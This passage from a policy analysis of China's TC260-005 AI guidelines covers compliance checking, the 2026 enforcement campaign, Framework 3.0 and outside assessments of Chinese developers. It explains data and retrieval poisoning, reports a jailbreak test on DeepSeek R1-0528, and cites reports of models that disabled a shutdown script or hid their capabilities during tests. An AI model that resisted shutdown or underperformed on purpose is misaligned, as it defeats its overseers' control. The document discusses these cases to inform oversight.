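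An assessor can find more detail on emergencies in another TC260 text, the committee's September 2025 practice guide on classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covers the guide. A company that has not decided in advance which incidents are serious will lose time deciding when an incident happens.

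### Who could do the checking

The official interpretation contains no instruction to check compliance. Officials have been more specific about TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told China Central Television that its approach combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification, and spot checks by regulators. The same combination would suit TC260-005.

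The company has the best access but also the strongest reason to find nothing wrong, so it should let someone outside the engineering team choose the files. It can run most of the checklist every quarter at little cost. This helps it find faults, but a bank that wants to buy the software should ask for more than the company's own results.

A testing institution is more independent, although the company usually pays it, but it may lack the necessary methods. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, warned in its January 2026 report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that AI safety is becoming harder to test and that older management methods suit it poorly. Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre told China Central Television that regular professional testing is still missing for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source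 components, and the strength of models' safeguards. A testing firm could therefore check the loan company's stop function today, but would have more trouble certifying the language model behind its chat assistant.

Industry bodies could help small firms by pooling experience. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance proposed in the same broadcast that these bodies publish case studies, share news of incidents, and write group standards that could later become industry or national ones. If one lender discovered that its model did not account for pensions, others could check theirs the same week. Industry bodies are less convincing as judges of whether a member has broken the rules, because they depend on members' fees.

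Regulators can demand documents that a company would not show anyone else. They have no mandate to enforce TC260-005, but they could use it to decide what to ask. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use Framework 3.0, which is also voluntary, in this way. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow, and in the original Chinese interview he compares it to a ruler for measuring companies. He adds that companies can gain users' trust by voluntarily adopting the recommendations, though only if users can tell that a company has done so.

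Hong Kong, which has its own privacy law, offers an example of a regulator's check. On the day TC260 released the guidelines, the city's privacy commissioner published findings on 60 organisations, 95 per cent of which used AI. According to Li, every organisation under review had set retention periods for personal data and had security measures, and most kept a person "in the loop". Li sees this as a sign of prudence. The findings show that these arrangements exist, but it is harder to establish whether they work. A person in the loop can still miss errors, as the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions did.

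### The 2026 enforcement campaign

Shortly after the guidelines came out, Li reported that regulators in Shanghai, Zhejiang and several other provinces had launched a four-month campaign to enforce AI rules. The campaign covered the safety of training data, AI "poisoning", the use of AI for misinformation, illegal content, and harm to children.

Poisoning means planting false or malicious material where a model will pick it up. TC260's Framework 3.0 includes both tampering with training data and later changes to the documents, web pages or stored memories that a model draws on. For example, a fraudster could publish dozens of pages claiming that the loan company charges a "release fee" before it pays out. A public chatbot that searches the web might repeat the claim, and applicants would send the fee to the fraudster. The loan company's own assistant is safer because it relies on documents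 the company chose, provided few employees can edit them.

Li does not connect the campaign with TC260-005, and reading the campaign as enforcement of the guidelines would be a mistake. Binding rules, including the interim measures on generative AI, already cover most of its targets. Li also gives no figures for inspections or fines, so it is hard to judge how strict the campaign is. It is more useful as a guide to officials' priorities. An inspector with this list would probably ask the loan company where its training data came from before asking how long its officers spend on each file.

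### TC260's next standards

TC260 was already working on more precise texts when it released the guidelines. Trivium China reported 16 proposed national standards from the May meeting of TC260's working group, but these could take more than a year to become final, and it is unclear whether any will turn the principles in TC260-005 into tests.

The prospects for checking compliance are clearer for agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a report on agent security that gives priority to a standard on testing and evaluation. The report mainly addresses practical failures such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and faults that spread from one system to the next. It also describes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system. A standard on these points could specify how fast a stop function should work, which TC260-005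 apparently does not.

### What Framework 3.0 makes more precise

TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan. Its preface names versions 1.0 and 2.0 as its basis. Neither the preface nor Xinhua's official announcement mentions TC260-005, so companies have to work out how the two documents relate. They overlap most on human control, which people must always keep under the framework's fifth governing principle.

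The framework is more useful than the guidelines for deciding how much checking an application needs, because under it, measures should match the application's risk grade, which depends on setting, intelligence and scale. An assessor could grade the loan company's chat assistant as it is now and again as an agent that submits applications. The setting and scale would stay the same, but the agent would act more independently, so it should have stricter controls. If the company uses the same controls for both, the assessor has something specific to question.

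TC260 introduced the grading principles in version 2.0, a year before version 3.0 (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, 2025). Version 2.0 also contained measures that an assessor can check, such as restoring an earlier version of a model, looking for weaknesses in outside tools, and keeping logs (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, 2025). For example, the loan company could show in an hour whether it can restore last month's scoring model.

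Version 3.0 has much more on agents. An appendix, about nine pages long in Chinese, covers how to manage their risks, and the main text sorts these risks into four groups. The examples and checks in the table are invented for the version of the loan company's assistant that fills in applications.

| Group of risks | What could go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent alters a figure in the loan database | Log in with the agent's account and try to alter one |
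| Reasoning and planning | The agent guesses a missing income to finish the job | Leave out a payslip and see whether the agent asks for it |
| Tools and outside services | A bank's data service returns a false balance | Connect a test copy that reports 9 million yuan for a student |
| Memory | The agent mentions one applicant's debts to another | Ask it about the previous applicant |

The framework also makes the stop function harder to test. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and continued their task, and of others that detected a test and concealed their capabilities. A stop button that only sends the agent an instruction is therefore weak evidence of human control. The company should be able to withdraw the agent's access to the database and the internet, and the assessor should test this while the agent is doing ordinary work. The scoring model does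 not need this precaution, because it only calculates a number.

The third appendix contains principles for trustworthy AI, which, as Wen notes, TC260 first set out in version 2.0. In a 2025 commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The idea is important, but it is about as hard to test as human leadership in TC260-005. The grading and the material on agents will be more useful to an assessor making a finding against a particular company.

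*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the countermeasures for open-source risks in version 2.0 of the framework as unsatisfying. TC260 concedes in version 3.0 that users of an open model can remove its safeguards and that a developer can't repair every copy. It also notes that the safety mechanisms of closed models are difficult for outsiders to audit. A lender has to accept one of these problems when it chooses a model, and its assessor should record which.

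### Do ethics codes change what developers do?

The best-known experiment gives little reason for optimism that developers will follow ethics guidelines. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants decided what to do in 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems at work. The researchers explicitly told some of them to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and observed no effect.

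With 168 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The participants also made hypothetical choices, after brief exposure to a text that nobody would hold them to. A company can do more than ask its engineers to read TC260-005. For example, it can change the software so that no refusal goes out until an officer has written a reason, which works even if the engineers have never heard of the guidelines. The experiment is stronger evidence against the common shortcut of emailing the nine principles to staff and recording them as implemented.

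China's experience with TC260-003 suggests that a text has more influence when an official procedure depends on it. No such procedure depended on the 2021 ethical norms, and TC260-005 is currently more like those norms than like TC260-003.

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a company changing a product because of the guidelines. SESEC describes wider adoption as an aim, not a result. Alibaba's ethics committee isn't evidence of adoption either, because it predates the guidelines. Six months is a short time, and a company might follow the advice without announcing it. But a regulator or researcher who wants to know whether the guidelines work should start measuring soon. A simple start would be to survey how 100 apps let users refuse AI, then repeat the survey a year later.

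### How Chinese companies perform in outside assessments

Independent assessors have found weak safety practices at several Chinese developers, although the most detailed results predate the guidelines. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published grades that outside experts had given eight companies. DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba's cloud business received a D minus. No company scored above a C plus, and Meta and xAI were also in the D range.

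These grades partly measure how much a company publishes about its safety work. In an earlier edition, the institute acknowledged that Chinese companies have less of a tradition of publishing such policies, and that they rely less on self-regulation because China already regulates AI. A company with good internal controls but no public documents would get a poor grade. Someone assessing the loan company's supplier should ask for the unpublished test results before drawing conclusions from a D.

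Testing the models avoids this problem. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common technique for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. Still, the gap is too large to be just a matter of emphasis, and other laboratories can repeat the test because anyone can download the model.

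Chinese testers have also published poor results. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology in which all fifteen models tested invented facts in more than 10 per cent of cases. The loan company's assistant might likewise invent a reason for a refusal. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

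More recent monitoring shows mixed results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so a change in method may explain part of the rise.

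Some Chinese developers have become more careful. Concordia AI's briefings in September and October covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and restrictions on using Kimi, another Chinese model, for cyberattacks. These steps mostly concern dangerous capabilities, while TC260-005 is mainly about everyday applications. A developer could take all of these steps and still give its customers no way to reach a person.

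### Companies as authors of their own standard

Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped write advice that an assessor may one day apply to them. They therefore have good reason to prefer broad principles, which cost little to follow and are hard to fail. They may also favour demands that they already meet and smaller competitors do not. The two pieces of April advice that may have been dropped, on replacing workers and on ethics impact assessments, would both have been inconvenient for them, but nothing indicates that a company asked for their removal.

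The people who draft standards need practical knowledge of AI systems. Officials who have never operated a language model might require a company to reproduce every chat answer word for word, which is often impossible, or to have a person approve every reply, which would force the service to close. Engineers know which records a system can keep and how quickly somebody can stop it. Companies either don't follow a standard written without this knowledge or only produce paperwork for it.

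This argument supports consulting companies more strongly than it supports letting them decide how strict the standard should be. An engineer can explain that stopping a model takes two minutes, but the people it might harm in the meantime should also have a say in whether that is acceptable. A broader group wrote the January draft on the security of AI applications. Of the 22 organisations that 姚, 郝 and colleagues name, six are technology companies, two are banks, and most of the rest are public bodies, including data centres for health, education and emergency management. Yet even this list includes no consumer association or trade union.

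The public comment period lasted only ten days, which gave such groups little time to make up for their absence. TC260 could answer much of the criticism by publishing the comments it received in April, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Readers could see who had asked for the three additional principles and whether anyone had asked for the clause on jobs to be removed.
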